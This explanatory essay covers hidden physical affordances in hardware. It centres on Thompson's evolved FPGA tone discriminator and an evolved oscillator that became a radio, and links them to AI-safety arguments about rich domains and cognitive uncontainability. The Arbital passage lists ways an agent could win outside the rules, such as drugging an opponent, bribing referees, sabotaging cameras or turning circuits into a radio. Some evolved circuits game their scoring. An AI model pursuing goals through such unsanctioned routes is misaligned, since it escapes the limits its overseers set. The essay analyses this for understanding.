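# Unforeseen physical affordances found by automated search and by security attackers

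## What a design model leaves out, and the claim built on it

A hidden affordance is a usable physical behaviour of a device that its design model leaves out. The design model is the simplified description that designers and users reason with, such as "this cell computes AND" or "this memory keeps its contents until a program changes them". The physical device also warms up, draws current unevenly, takes longer over some operations than others and disturbs the components next to it. Since the 1990s, two groups of researchers have used such behaviour. One group runs automated searches, in which a program evolves circuit designs by trial and error on real chips, and has obtained circuits that depend on electrical effects digital design normally suppresses. The other group, security researchers, has used physical effects in memory chips and processors to alter or steal data that the machine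 should have protected.

Some writers on AI safety draw a larger conclusion from such cases. They argue that if a search this crude finds uses nobody intended, then an agent much more intelligent than people would find far more, people could not foresee which ones, and further intelligence would keep bringing gains. Whether that follows depends partly on what a design model omits and why, which a single logic gate can illustrate.

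### One logic gate

An inverter is a logic gate that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Physically, it is a few transistors with an input wire and an output wire, and the voltage on each wire varies continuously.

Engineers could in principle represent each number directly as a voltage. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), the text of an undergraduate lecture, explains why they don't. Its example is a black-and-white picture encoded as voltages between 0 and 1 volt and passed through a chain of blocks that copy or invert it. No real block is exact, so a copying block that receives V volts puts out V plus some small error. The resulting voltage is also a valid value for a slightly different picture, so no later block can detect the error. These errors accumulate, making the picture blurrier as the chain gets longer.

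The remedy is to use the continuous voltage to carry only two values, with a gap between them, and to hold outputs to a stricter standard than inputs. Four thresholds do this:

$$V_{OL} < V_{IL} < V_{IH} < V_{OH}$$

A gate sending a 0 must output a voltage no higher than $V_{OL}$, and a gate receiving a 0 must accept any voltage up to $V_{IL}$ as a 0. For a 1, the sender must output at least $V_{OH}$, and the receiver must accept any voltage down to $V_{IH}$. The differences between the sending and receiving thresholds are the noise margins. The range between $V_{IL}$ and $V_{IH}$ is the forbidden zone, and the specification requires nothing of a gate whose input falls there.

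The lecture works through an inverter with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 3 and 3.5 volts. A 0 that leaves one gate at 0.5 volts can pick up half a volt of noise and still count as a 0 at the next gate. As the inverter's input rises from 1 volt to 3, its output must fall from at least 3.5 volts to at most 0.5. The output therefore changes by at least three volts while the input changes by two, so somewhere in that range it must change at least 1.5 times as fast as the input. Engineers call this ratio the gain, and a device with a gain above 1 is an amplifier, so the inverter must be one. MIT's *The Digital Abstraction* (2023), a later lecture on the same subject, adds that such a device must be active, meaning that it feeds energy into the signal. This lets each stage cancel noise that an analog chain would pass on.

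A logic gate is an analog amplifier that people operate in a particular way. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson's 1996 paper on circuits bred by automated search, describes gates as high-gain arrangements of a few transistors that are usually saturated, meaning driven to one end of their range or the other. Engineers label the two ends 0 and 1.

The labels 0 and 1 hold only under certain rules. Each gate must accept valid inputs, produce valid outputs, match a table of outputs for every combination of inputs, and settle within a stated maximum delay. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture calls these four requirements the static discipline. In the wiring, exactly one source must feed each input, and no path may loop back to where it began. If a design follows these rules, one can trace the signals through any assembly of gates, however large, and show that the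 assembly also obeys the static discipline. (Memory does need loops, which designers allow only if the feedback acts at particular instants, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every amplifier has time to saturate before its input changes again.) If a circuit breaks the rules, its transistors still obey physics, but the description in 0s and 1s fails.

### Why engineers leave so much out

To leave nothing out, a designer would need coupled equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon on the chip, at every stage of the work. Thompson calls this impractical and says engineers instead break the system into parts small enough to understand one at a time, and restrict how the parts may interact so that the interactions are understandable too. They then repeat both steps at the next level up, treating each finished assembly as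 a single part.

The result is a stack of descriptions, each coarser than the one below. In *Inside the Digital Gate*, a lecture from an MIT electronics course, Agarwal retraces the lower part of the stack, starting from Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields everywhere in space. Lumping matter into separate components such as resistors gives circuit theory, and lumping voltages into a high and a low level gives digital logic. The benefit, according to a slide by Agarwal and Lang (2007) in *Circuits and Electronics*, is that people who design digital logic do not have to care what is inside a gate. Programmers, who work further up the stack, do not have to care about gates.

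Some of the behaviour the stack omits appears only when somebody breaks the rules, for example by leaving a voltage in the forbidden zone or wiring a loop with no clock. Other omitted behaviour occurs all the time in circuits that follow every rule. For example, the timing rule sets only an upper limit on delay, so a gate can be within specification even if its output settles sooner for some inputs than for others. Circuits also draw current, give off heat and emit radio waves, none of which is recorded in the table of 0s and 1s.

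### Affordances, seen and hidden

Only some of the behaviours that a design model omits are useful to anyone. The word for these, "affordance", comes from psychology. James J. Gibson made up the noun in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, to mean what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A level, flat, wide and rigid surface affords support. If it is also knee-high, it affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. An affordance is therefore a relation between a thing and a particular agent. It does not depend on what the agent needs at the moment. In Gibson's example, a postbox affords letter-mailing even when nobody has a letter to post. One object can also have several uses, as a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the bob of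 a pendulum. Gibson adds that, for all we know, the environment has many offerings that no animal has yet used.

Designers adopted the term "affordance" and for a while used it loosely. Norman (1999) accepts part of the blame in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*. Norman's 1988 book on everyday objects had spread the term among designers, but it was about perceived affordances, the actions a user believes are possible. In Gibson's view, as Norman restates it, real affordances need not be visible, known or desirable. For instance, every computer screen within reach affords touching, though only some screens respond to touch.

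The phrase "hidden affordance" is older than that correction. Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, separated whether an affordance exists from whether people have any perceptual information about it. A pit covered by brush still affords falling, so it has a hidden affordance. A handle on a locked door is a false affordance, because the door looks as if it can be pulled open when it can't.

Nobody can tell what a logic gate does by looking at it, though. Engineers learn it from the specification, so for circuits the design model takes the place of Gaver's perceptual information. A hidden affordance is therefore, as defined at the head of this section, a behaviour that some agent can use and that the design model omits. The definition doesn't require engineers to be unaware of the behaviour; they may know all about it and rightly leave it out of the model. Affordances are also relative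 to agents, so a program that can time events to a billionth of a second has affordances that a slower program on the same machine lacks.

### Unmodelled, unforeseen, unlistable

People discussing surprising behaviour in machines tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a behaviour was not in the model, that nobody foresaw it, and that nobody could have listed it in advance.

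A behaviour is unmodelled if the description of the system leaves it out, which one can check by reading the description. Electrical noise is unmodelled in this sense because the bits have no place for it, but engineers foresee it very well. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture lists many sources of noise, including voltage drops along wires, capacitive coupling between neighbouring conductors, inductance in the leads, variation in manufacture, thermal noise and outside electromagnetic fields. According to the same passage, engineers can predict how large the noise will be and set the thresholds to suit. They leave it out of the description deliberately, with a prediction of its size.

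A behaviour was unforeseen at a given date if nobody had thought of it by then, and only the historical record can establish that. A warning published ten years earlier shows that the behaviour was foreseen, even if the people who built the device never read it. A behaviour can also go unforeseen when it would have been easy to list. A gate with three inputs has only eight possible input combinations, but a careless designer may still never check one of them.

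The strongest claim is that no procedure could have produced the list. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), a paper on why physical law does not determine the course of evolution, argues for this using the example of a screwdriver. Its premises are that the number of uses of a screwdriver, alone or with other things, is indefinite, and that these uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order in which to work through them. It concludes that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, and that in general no algorithm can search for a new one. The paper hedges this conclusion slightly ("We believe this conclusion is correct").

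*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) makes a similar case with an engine block. The block can serve as a paperweight, and its corners can crack a coconut, but the second use cannot be deduced from the first. The paper argues that nobody can prove whether the uses of an engine block are the same as those of a screwdriver, because two sets are equal only if they have the same members and these uses cannot be listed. From this it draws the much broader conclusion that mathematics founded on set theory cannot deduce how the biosphere will evolve.

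Both arguments are about listing the complete set of uses. They do not show that any particular use was impossible to anticipate, and plenty of people could think of the coconut. Listing uses is also different from bounding their effects. The engineer's list of noise sources is endless too, but the noise margin limits the combined effect they may have on a signal.

### Rich domains and the chess game

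The AI safety version of the unlistability claim is stated in terms of rich domains. A domain is a setting in which an agent pursues a goal. It is rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. The space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones, and we don't know enough about how the domain works to easily rule out an event or be certain that a goal is unreachable. Among games treated as pure logic, tic-tac-toe is at the narrow end of the scale, and chess and Go are somewhat richer. Tic-tac-toe played by two people in a room is richer than any of these, and the physical world as a whole is the richest domain.

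*Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a draft entry on Arbital, an online reference site on AI alignment, illustrates the claim in its title with a game of chess played across a real board. A player who wants to win can look for a strong move or one that suits the opponent's particular psychology. The player can also annoy or drug the opponent, offer to lose future games, shift pieces while nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Later in the list, the entry includes forcing badly designed circuits to act as a radio to reach a nearby wireless network, which echoes an experiment in which a search for an oscillator produced a radio receiver instead. The rules of chess cover only the choice of move, so they can guarantee that a bishop stays on squares of its own colour but place no limit on what happens to the referees,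 the cameras or the opponent.

The reason given for the proposition is that most things in the world are entangled with many others. But entanglement alone is not enough to create an affordance, as a counterexample in the draft's notes shows. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a very slight, unmodelled pull on the moon, but even a very capable AI seems to have no way to isolate an effect there that it could control.

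Richness can make an agent harder to anticipate. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or sharply predict what it can and cannot do. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it will not reach out and knock the board over. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is also containable if it really cannot act outside the game, since people who know the basic strategy can always draw against it.

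Superior intelligence is the classic source of uncontainability but not the only one. Yudkowsky notes that a program less competent than a person overall can still be unpredictable if it searches a part of the space that people handle badly. He adds that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. In strong uncontainability, the agent relies on facts we do not have, so we would not recognise its plan as a good one even if we saw it. For example, someone in the eleventh century could have followed a plan to cool a house by running river water over the walls, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to do the same thing.

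"Almost all" is vague, so Arbital's draft gives an operational version. It says we should assign a probability of at least 1/3 that a superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human ability, is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. The oracle is a hypothetical machine that people would consult only to learn whether mathematical statements have proofs from the standard axioms of set theory. The 1/3 is a recommended degree of uncertainty, and nobody has measured it. The claim is also much weaker than some later uses of the term. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for the unpredictability of AI, which he counts among the field's impossibility results.

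### From hidden affordances to returns on intelligence

None of this yet concerns how much intelligence is worth. The argument that gets from one to the other has four links:

1. Devices have physical behaviours that their design models omit.
2. Some of those behaviours are useful to some agent, and nobody can list the useful ones in advance.
3. A more intelligent agent finds more of them, including some that people would not have thought of or would not recognise as useful.
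4. What the agent finds pays well enough to keep the returns to intelligence high.

Returns to intelligence are the gains an agent makes toward its goals from each increase in its cognitive ability. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky discusses a special case, returns on cognitive reinvestment, where an AI uses its ability to build a smarter version of itself. He identifies these returns as the key issue in whether such a process could continue far past the human level.

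"High" also needs a definition. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?*, a forum post by a sceptic, gives a usable one in describing the view the sceptic doubts. In that view, the marginal returns on cognitive investment either do not diminish or diminish only gracefully around the limit of human ability and just beyond it. Under this definition, the fourth link requires more than a steady supply of new tricks, because each further step in ability has to bring in about as much as the step before it, or a little less.

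## A circuit evolved to use the analog behaviour of its chip

The best-known evidence for the first three links of this argument is an experiment Thompson ran at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. He used a program to evolve circuits on a real chip. The program scored the circuits only on their behaviour and enforced none of the rules that make it valid to describe a circuit in 0s and 1s. The winning circuit relied on a physical effect that Thompson and a colleague later tried hard to identify but could not.

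The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose logic cells and wiring can be reconfigured by loading new bits. It has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell has a function unit, which can compute any logical function of two inputs, and switches that select which of the four neighbouring cells feed that unit. The switches also select whether the cell sends on its own result or a neighbour's signal in each direction. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, where 18 bits per cell, or 1,800 in all, specified the whole circuit. No string of bits could damage the chip, because its internal connections run one way and can never join two outputs, so the program could load any string without checking it first.

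The circuit had to distinguish two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, each supplied as a square wave, a voltage that switches between low and high. It had to output 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock would make this trivial, since the circuit could count ticks during each cycle, and a resistor and capacitor outside the chip would also work. Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but the input cycles last 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds, which Thompson puts at five orders of magnitude longer. Many people thought a hundred cells alone could not do it.

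### Breeding circuits by score

An evolutionary algorithm is a loop that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one with a formula called the fitness function, and builds the next population from altered copies of the candidates that did well. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field, name the genetic algorithm as the type that circuit researchers use most. It stores each candidate as a string of bits. Crossover exchanges bits between two parent strings, and mutation flips bits at random. (Some of the fuzzers that test processors for flaws run much the same loop.)

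Thompson's version kept 50 strings, all random at the start, and each generation went as follows:

1. The program reset the chip, loaded a string and played the resulting circuit ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in a newly shuffled order. An analog integrator added up the output voltage over each tone.
2. After scoring all 50 circuits, the program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism.
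3. It bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. The top-ranked string could expect twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one.
4. With probability 0.7, it cut two parents at the same random point and joined the front of one to the back of the other. It then flipped bits at a rate that averaged 2.7 per string.

This is intrinsic evolution, in which every candidate runs on real hardware rather than in simulation. The algorithm had no description of the chip's insides and received only a score for each string.

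To compute the score, let $i_t$ be the integrator's reading at the end of tone $t$, $S_1$ the set of five 1 kHz tones and $S_{10}$ the set of five 10 kHz tones. As Thompson defines it,

$$\text{fitness}=\frac{1}{10}\left|\;k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t\;-\;k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\;\right|$$

with $k_1 = 1/30730.746$ and $k_2 = 1/30527.973$. A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs widely between the two tones. Because of the absolute value, it makes no difference which tone gets the high output.

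The odd-looking constants compensate for a slight difference in how the integrator measured the two square waves. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output should score zero, because its output is high half the time at either frequency. The difference in measurement gave such circuits a score anyway, so the first unmodelled physical effect rewarded in this work was in the measuring equipment. With both constants set to 1, these useless circuits became a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score, and the search got stuck there.

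Thompson's earlier attempts failed. They used a cruder score that recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. This kind of search needs a path of very small improvements that each raise the score, but under the cruder score a voltage that had moved only part of the way earned nothing. The noise margins described earlier keep such small differences from affecting the next gate, but the search depended on measuring them.

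Each trial took about five seconds, nearly all of it spent playing tones to the circuit. Testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations makes 250,000 trials, which would take 1.25 million seconds, or a little over two weeks. Thompson gives the total as two to three weeks and says it used no human time, since he worked on something else while the experiment ran. There are $2^{1800}$ possible strings, roughly $10^{542}$, so the search tried almost none of them.

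That ratio overstates the difficulty of the search, because an enormous number of strings describe circuits that behave alike. The final circuit needed only about a third of its cells, and the bits for cells that don't influence the output can take any value. The population had also become genetically uniform before its scores began to rise. According to Gordon and Bentley's review, traditional theory predicts that a genetic algorithm will stop making progress in that state, but this population drifted along neutral networks, which are chains of strings that differ by small mutations but score the same. Some of these chains lead to strings from which improvement is possible.

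### From a flat line to a clean answer

Thompson kept an oscilloscope attached to the output pin throughout so he could watch the best circuit of each generation. The best of the 50 random strings held its output at 5 volts whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220 the leading circuit was mostly copying its input, but on the high half of the wave it added a ripple that a digital reading would miss. The ripple was faster than the chip can switch between logic levels and centred a little below the normal voltage for a 1.

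At generation 650 the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional drops, and still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100 the 1 kHz response was almost perfect, but 300 generations later the population had lost it. The best circuit's output was now mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. The waveforms improved gradually, and by generation 2,800 the output had reversed to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. The only remaining defect was rapid flickering during the 10 kHz tone. The output looked right at generation 3,500, the last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and nothing visible changed in the final thousand generations.

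An engineer working on paper would probably not have followed this route. The search passed through circuits whose outputs were neither 0 nor 1, and it replaced a partial solution that looked tidy with an untidy one. This required no insight into the chip, because a slightly higher score was enough for a string to leave more offspring.

### Thirty-two cells

Thompson then worked out which parts of the final circuit mattered. He traced every wire and function unit that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of the parts. In a stricter second test, a program picked a cell at random, clamped its function output to a constant 0 or 1, and ran a longer trial than those used in the evolution. If the score held, the program left the clamp in place and moved on to another cell. Some cells in the top-left corner had so little influence that the program could clamp any one of them without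 detecting a drop in the score, although clamping all of them did noticeable damage. For those cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to look for stray spikes.

Thirty-two cells remained. Wire-tracing had found no connected path from several of them to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. For most of these the effect was slight, a few unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. The exception was a cell at the bottom right. Two live signals passed through it on their way elsewhere, but no other cell used the result of its own function unit. Clamping that result still degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells acted on their immediate neighbours through the shared power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

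Retellings often give other numbers. In a forum comment, rkagerer says the circuit reduces to 37 logic gates. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, say it used 100 of 24,000 available gates. Thompson himself counted 32 cells, each of which can do somewhat more than one simple gate. The figure of 100 matches the number of cells he let the search use, out of 4,096 on the chip.

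Thompson thinks it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon to solve the same problem, though he concedes that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". The comparison also depends on the ban on clocks and outside components, since either one would make the problem almost trivial.

### Heat, cold and a different patch of silicon

The circuit had no clock, so its timing had to come from the chip's physical properties, which vary with temperature. During the evolution, the chip's case was at 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At that temperature, the output was a steady 5 volts for any input above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any input below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, the output pulsed, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. Both test tones were well outside this band.

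Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Each change shifted the circuit's whole response along the frequency scale until one of the tones no longer gave a steady output. When hot, the circuit pulsed low for a small part of the time during the 10 kHz tone, and when cold, it pulsed high during the 1 kHz tone. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree range in which the population had evolved, and Thompson saw no reason to expect it to work outside that range.

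To test whether the circuit also depended on its particular patch of silicon, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, which took about seven hours at five seconds a trial, the population was perfect again. When Thompson moved it back to the original region, the current best circuit again did worse, while another member was perfect.

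This is milder than the common version of the story, in which the circuit works on only one chip. The best circuit was tuned to its location, but the population was varied enough to cope with a move. Thompson and Layzell (1999) report in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* that performance was also "degraded" on a second chip of the same model, but they do not describe it as lost.

### A circuit that times a pulse while standing still

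Thompson and Layzell made a long attempt to find out how the circuit works. They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drew the corresponding diagram. It had three parts, A, B and C, with several feedback loops that no clock controlled, so they did not expect the diagram to capture everything. But the diagram showed that whenever the circuit's input was 1, a cascade of gates cut every loop in A and B. Gates can do this because, for example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever arrives at the other. Within 20 nanoseconds all the gates in those two parts had settled to fixed values, and they stayed there until the input fell.

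Measurements showed that part C, a loop that supplied the output, also did not change during the pulse. The output changed only just after the input dropped. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit could also classify an isolated pulse, which evolution had never required. A short pulse set the output high and a long one set it low, both within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end.

The pulses last 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone and 500 for the 1 kHz tone, so for more than 99.9% of even the shorter pulse, no gate in the circuit changed state. Yet when the pulse ended, the circuit's response depended on the pulse's length. The gates' logical states were the same after 50 microseconds as after 500, so something else on the chip must have varied with the elapsed time.

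Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption, which rises when gates switch, fell back to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals one at a time to an outside pin. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity. Finally, they designed a fast two-cell detector to find any pulses too brief to have been seen, and it detected none.

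They also tried to reproduce the circuit outside the FPGA. A digital simulation, run with many different delays and stray capacitances, never distinguished the tones. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, copying how the FPGA implements its gates and imitating the relative delays, but this version didn't work either.

Thompson and Layzell found the best clue in the history of the evolutionary run, where they located the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length, whereas its immediate predecessor's output always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should have no logical effect, such as which neighbour a cell took an unused input from.

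This let Thompson and Layzell explain most of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, part A is released and begins to oscillate. The first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation differ according to how long the pulse lasted, and B and C convert that difference into a steady high or low. The researchers could simulate this conversion, which depends critically on the delays along the wires from A to B and C. The unconnected cells all lie on or next to those wires, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip. The cells therefore seem to fine-tune the delays. Some retellings suggest a more exotic mechanism, a private radio link between cells.

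The authors could not determine what sets A's starting condition. They guess that some unidentified parasitic capacitance, an unintended ability of nearby conductors to store charge, slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they say they cannot be sure. They had ruled out ongoing circuit activity, self-heating, and metastability, in which a circuit hovers for a while between two stable states.

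Thompson and Layzell did not know how the circuit measured time, but they judged it highly unlikely to misbehave after hours of working correctly. Evolution tests each candidate so briefly that a circuit with such a fault could still be selected. In this circuit, however, every high half-cycle of the input returns all the circuitry to the same fixed logical state, so slow faults cannot build up.

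The timing effect is clearly unmodelled, since the FPGA's logical description cannot represent it. Whether it was unforeseen depends on how specifically one describes it. Thompson removed the usual rules so that evolution could use the silicon's natural behaviour, and engineers have long known about stray capacitance. But nobody predicted this particular use of it, and the people who studied it most closely could not identify the effect afterwards. This supports the third link only in part, because the searcher was a simple loop with no understanding of electronics. It relied instead on direct access to the hardware, a finely graded score and a quarter of a million attempts.

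### One chip or every chip

A circuit that relies on the peculiarities of its chip is a poor product because it may not work on another. A design that keeps to the static discipline avoids this problem. Gordon and Bentley explain that the manufacturer guarantees its gates will behave as logic on any chip of that type, within stated operating conditions. An unconstrained circuit has no such guarantee. Thompson's initial remedy, proposed in the 1996 paper, was to select for circuits that worked under varied conditions by testing every candidate on about ten nominally identical chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

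Thompson developed the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley, he took the final population of the tone discriminator and continued evolving it on five FPGAs held at the limits of an "operational envelope". The envelope covered temperature, power supply, manufacturing variations, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five. Circuits that passed at these sampled points were not guaranteed to work everywhere between them.

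Testing evolving circuits on a sample of cases doesn't always produce circuits that work on the others. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's result with Miller and Thomson's attempt to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers, in which the researchers scored circuits on only some of the possible inputs. The circuits never evolved to handle the rest, even when each generation was tested on a new random selection.

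In a later experiment, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) again tested circuits across a range of conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that evolution could use or ignore. According to Gordon and Bentley, the resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly, although the experiment had not required a digital circuit. The simulated waveforms still contained many transient signals, and Thompson conjectured that evolution can find circuits that are valid as digital logic but unlike anything a human would design.

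This result complicates the question of hidden affordances. When the search had a clock and was under pressure to find a circuit that worked everywhere, it produced one that the standard description covers completely. The experiment introduced both changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered more. The clock alone might have been enough, since it removes the timekeeping problem that the unexplained effect had solved.

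The same trade-off appears when circuits are tested in a simulator. Gordon and Bentley report that Koza and colleagues evolved many analog circuits in the SPICE simulator but could not build them, in part because SPICE permits currents far higher than real components can carry. Stoica and colleagues had the opposite problem, as their transistor circuits worked on the chip but sometimes failed in simulation. They responded by scoring some members of each generation in hardware and others in simulation, which favours circuits that work in both. In each of these cases, evolution used whatever the test allowed, whether or not the intended device would behave the same way.

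At the end of the 1990s, it was still unclear how much the unconstrained approach could achieve. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) considered it established that conventional methods ignore most possible circuits and that evolution can explore some of the neglected regions. They called it a good working hypothesis that evolution can in practice produce better designs in those regions, and described useful and radically unconventional circuits as "in sight".

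### Replications on modern chips

Two decades later, such circuits had not become ordinary engineering practice. Whitley and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of suitable chips. The XC6200 series was unusual because its maker, Xilinx, documented what every configuration bit did, but Xilinx discontinued it soon after Thompson's experiments. Later manufacturers kept their configuration formats secret. Whitley and colleagues dispute other accounts, which stress that the experiments took a long time and scaled badly, but they acknowledge that most researchers now evolve circuits in simulation because manufacturers need designs that work on any device.

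Work on real FPGAs became possible again after hobbyists reverse-engineered the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap low-power chip. Whitley and colleagues used a block of 96 logic cells, each far more complicated than Thompson's. A full cell has 864 configuration bits, so they restricted the search to nearest-neighbour wiring and one logical function per cell. Loading each circuit took about 3.5 seconds.

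They first measured how much nominally identical chips differ. They loaded the same hand-designed loop of gates onto four chips under the same conditions, and it oscillated at 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. A design that relies on absolute timing would have to tolerate at least that much variation.

The researchers next evolved two kinds of circuit with no clock. One only had to make its output voltage swing widely. The other had to produce pulses at a target frequency, and its score was the inverse of the difference between the target and the number of pulses counted in one second. The spacing of the pulses did not affect the score. The best oscillator reached the maximum score with an output that stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, because the counter registered each recovery as a pulse. When the researchers measured it repeatedly, its frequency strayed from the target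 by as much as 100 Hz.

This circuit also worked poorly on other chips. On two of three other chips of the same model it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at around 30 kHz with a different waveform. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. The output recovered when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the output took several minutes to appear, as the chip warmed up. These failures are more drastic than the 7% loss Thompson saw, although that figure came from moving a circuit within one chip, and that circuit had been stable to begin with.

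Whitley and colleagues present the oscillator as a reproduction of an early Thompson circuit. Gordon and Bentley describe a low-frequency oscillator of Thompson's that ran in a digital simulation. If that is the same circuit, the 2021 version is more a new physical result than a reproduction. The group was still working on the tone discriminator in 2021. Its public software, *BitstreamEvolution*, has scoring options for pulse counts and voltage swings but none for telling tones apart.

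A separate project did evolve a tone discriminator on an iCE40. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes mapping Thompson's chip onto the newer one and repeating what it calls the field's most famous experiment, with over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches. The result shows that evolution can solve the task on a second kind of chip, but not whether the circuit uses ordinary logic or some analog quirk of its own silicon, since either can earn the same score. Telling these apart takes the slower work of clamping cells, simulating the design and moving it between chips, and even with that work Thompson and Layzell did not identify the central effect in their circuit.

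## An evolved oscillator that turned into a radio receiver

Thompson's tone discriminator was hard to explain partly because nobody could put a probe inside the chip. Layzell, who helped analyze it, built a circuit board on which a probe could reach every connection between components, and used it to evolve circuits from individual transistors. The best-known results come from a task that called for a steady oscillation, where some circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

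### A board for evolving with transistors

*The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes a triangular grid of wires joined by about 1,500 electronic switches. Up to six small boards plug into the grid, carrying whatever components the experimenter wants to try. A computer connects the components by opening and closing the switches, and Layzell estimates that the grid allows some $10^{420}$ different circuits. To find out which parts of a circuit mattered, he could swap a transistor for another of the same type, or rebuild the circuit elsewhere with ordinary resistors in place of the switches.

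The switches are themselves semiconductor devices. A closed switch behaves much like a 50-ohm resistor with a little capacitance and inductance, so it can become a working part of the circuit it is meant only to connect.

An oscillator is a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Designers usually set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Slower oscillations need a larger capacitor or resistor, and large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes Layzell's attempt to use a genetic algorithm much like Thompson's to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors.

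Oscillators are difficult to evolve from transistors. A loop of logic gates will probably oscillate, but a network of transistors does so only around precise operating voltages and currents, which random circuits almost never have. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of a real oscillation, the search could not get started, so he gave credit for the size of any output signal, even noise.

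The computer took 20 readings of each circuit, 100 microseconds apart. With $a$ as the average amplitude, $f$ as the average frequency, $f_{min}$ and $f_{max}$ as the lowest and highest frequencies read, and $k$ as a scaling constant, the fitness function was

$$\text{fitness}=\begin{cases} a+k\,\dfrac{f_{min}}{f_{max}}\left(f_{target}-|f_{target}-f|\right) & \text{if } f>60\text{ Hz}\\[2ex] a & \text{if } f\le 60\text{ Hz}\end{cases}$$

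The bracket is largest when the frequency matches the target. The fraction in front of it is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and shrinks as the frequency varies more. Layzell included the 60 Hz cut-off to avoid rewarding circuits for picking up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity.

Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell could not say exactly how these worked either. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit did not oscillate. They suspected that the switches played an important role, but the switches were the only part of the new board they still couldn't probe inside.

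### Tracks as an aerial

Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory.

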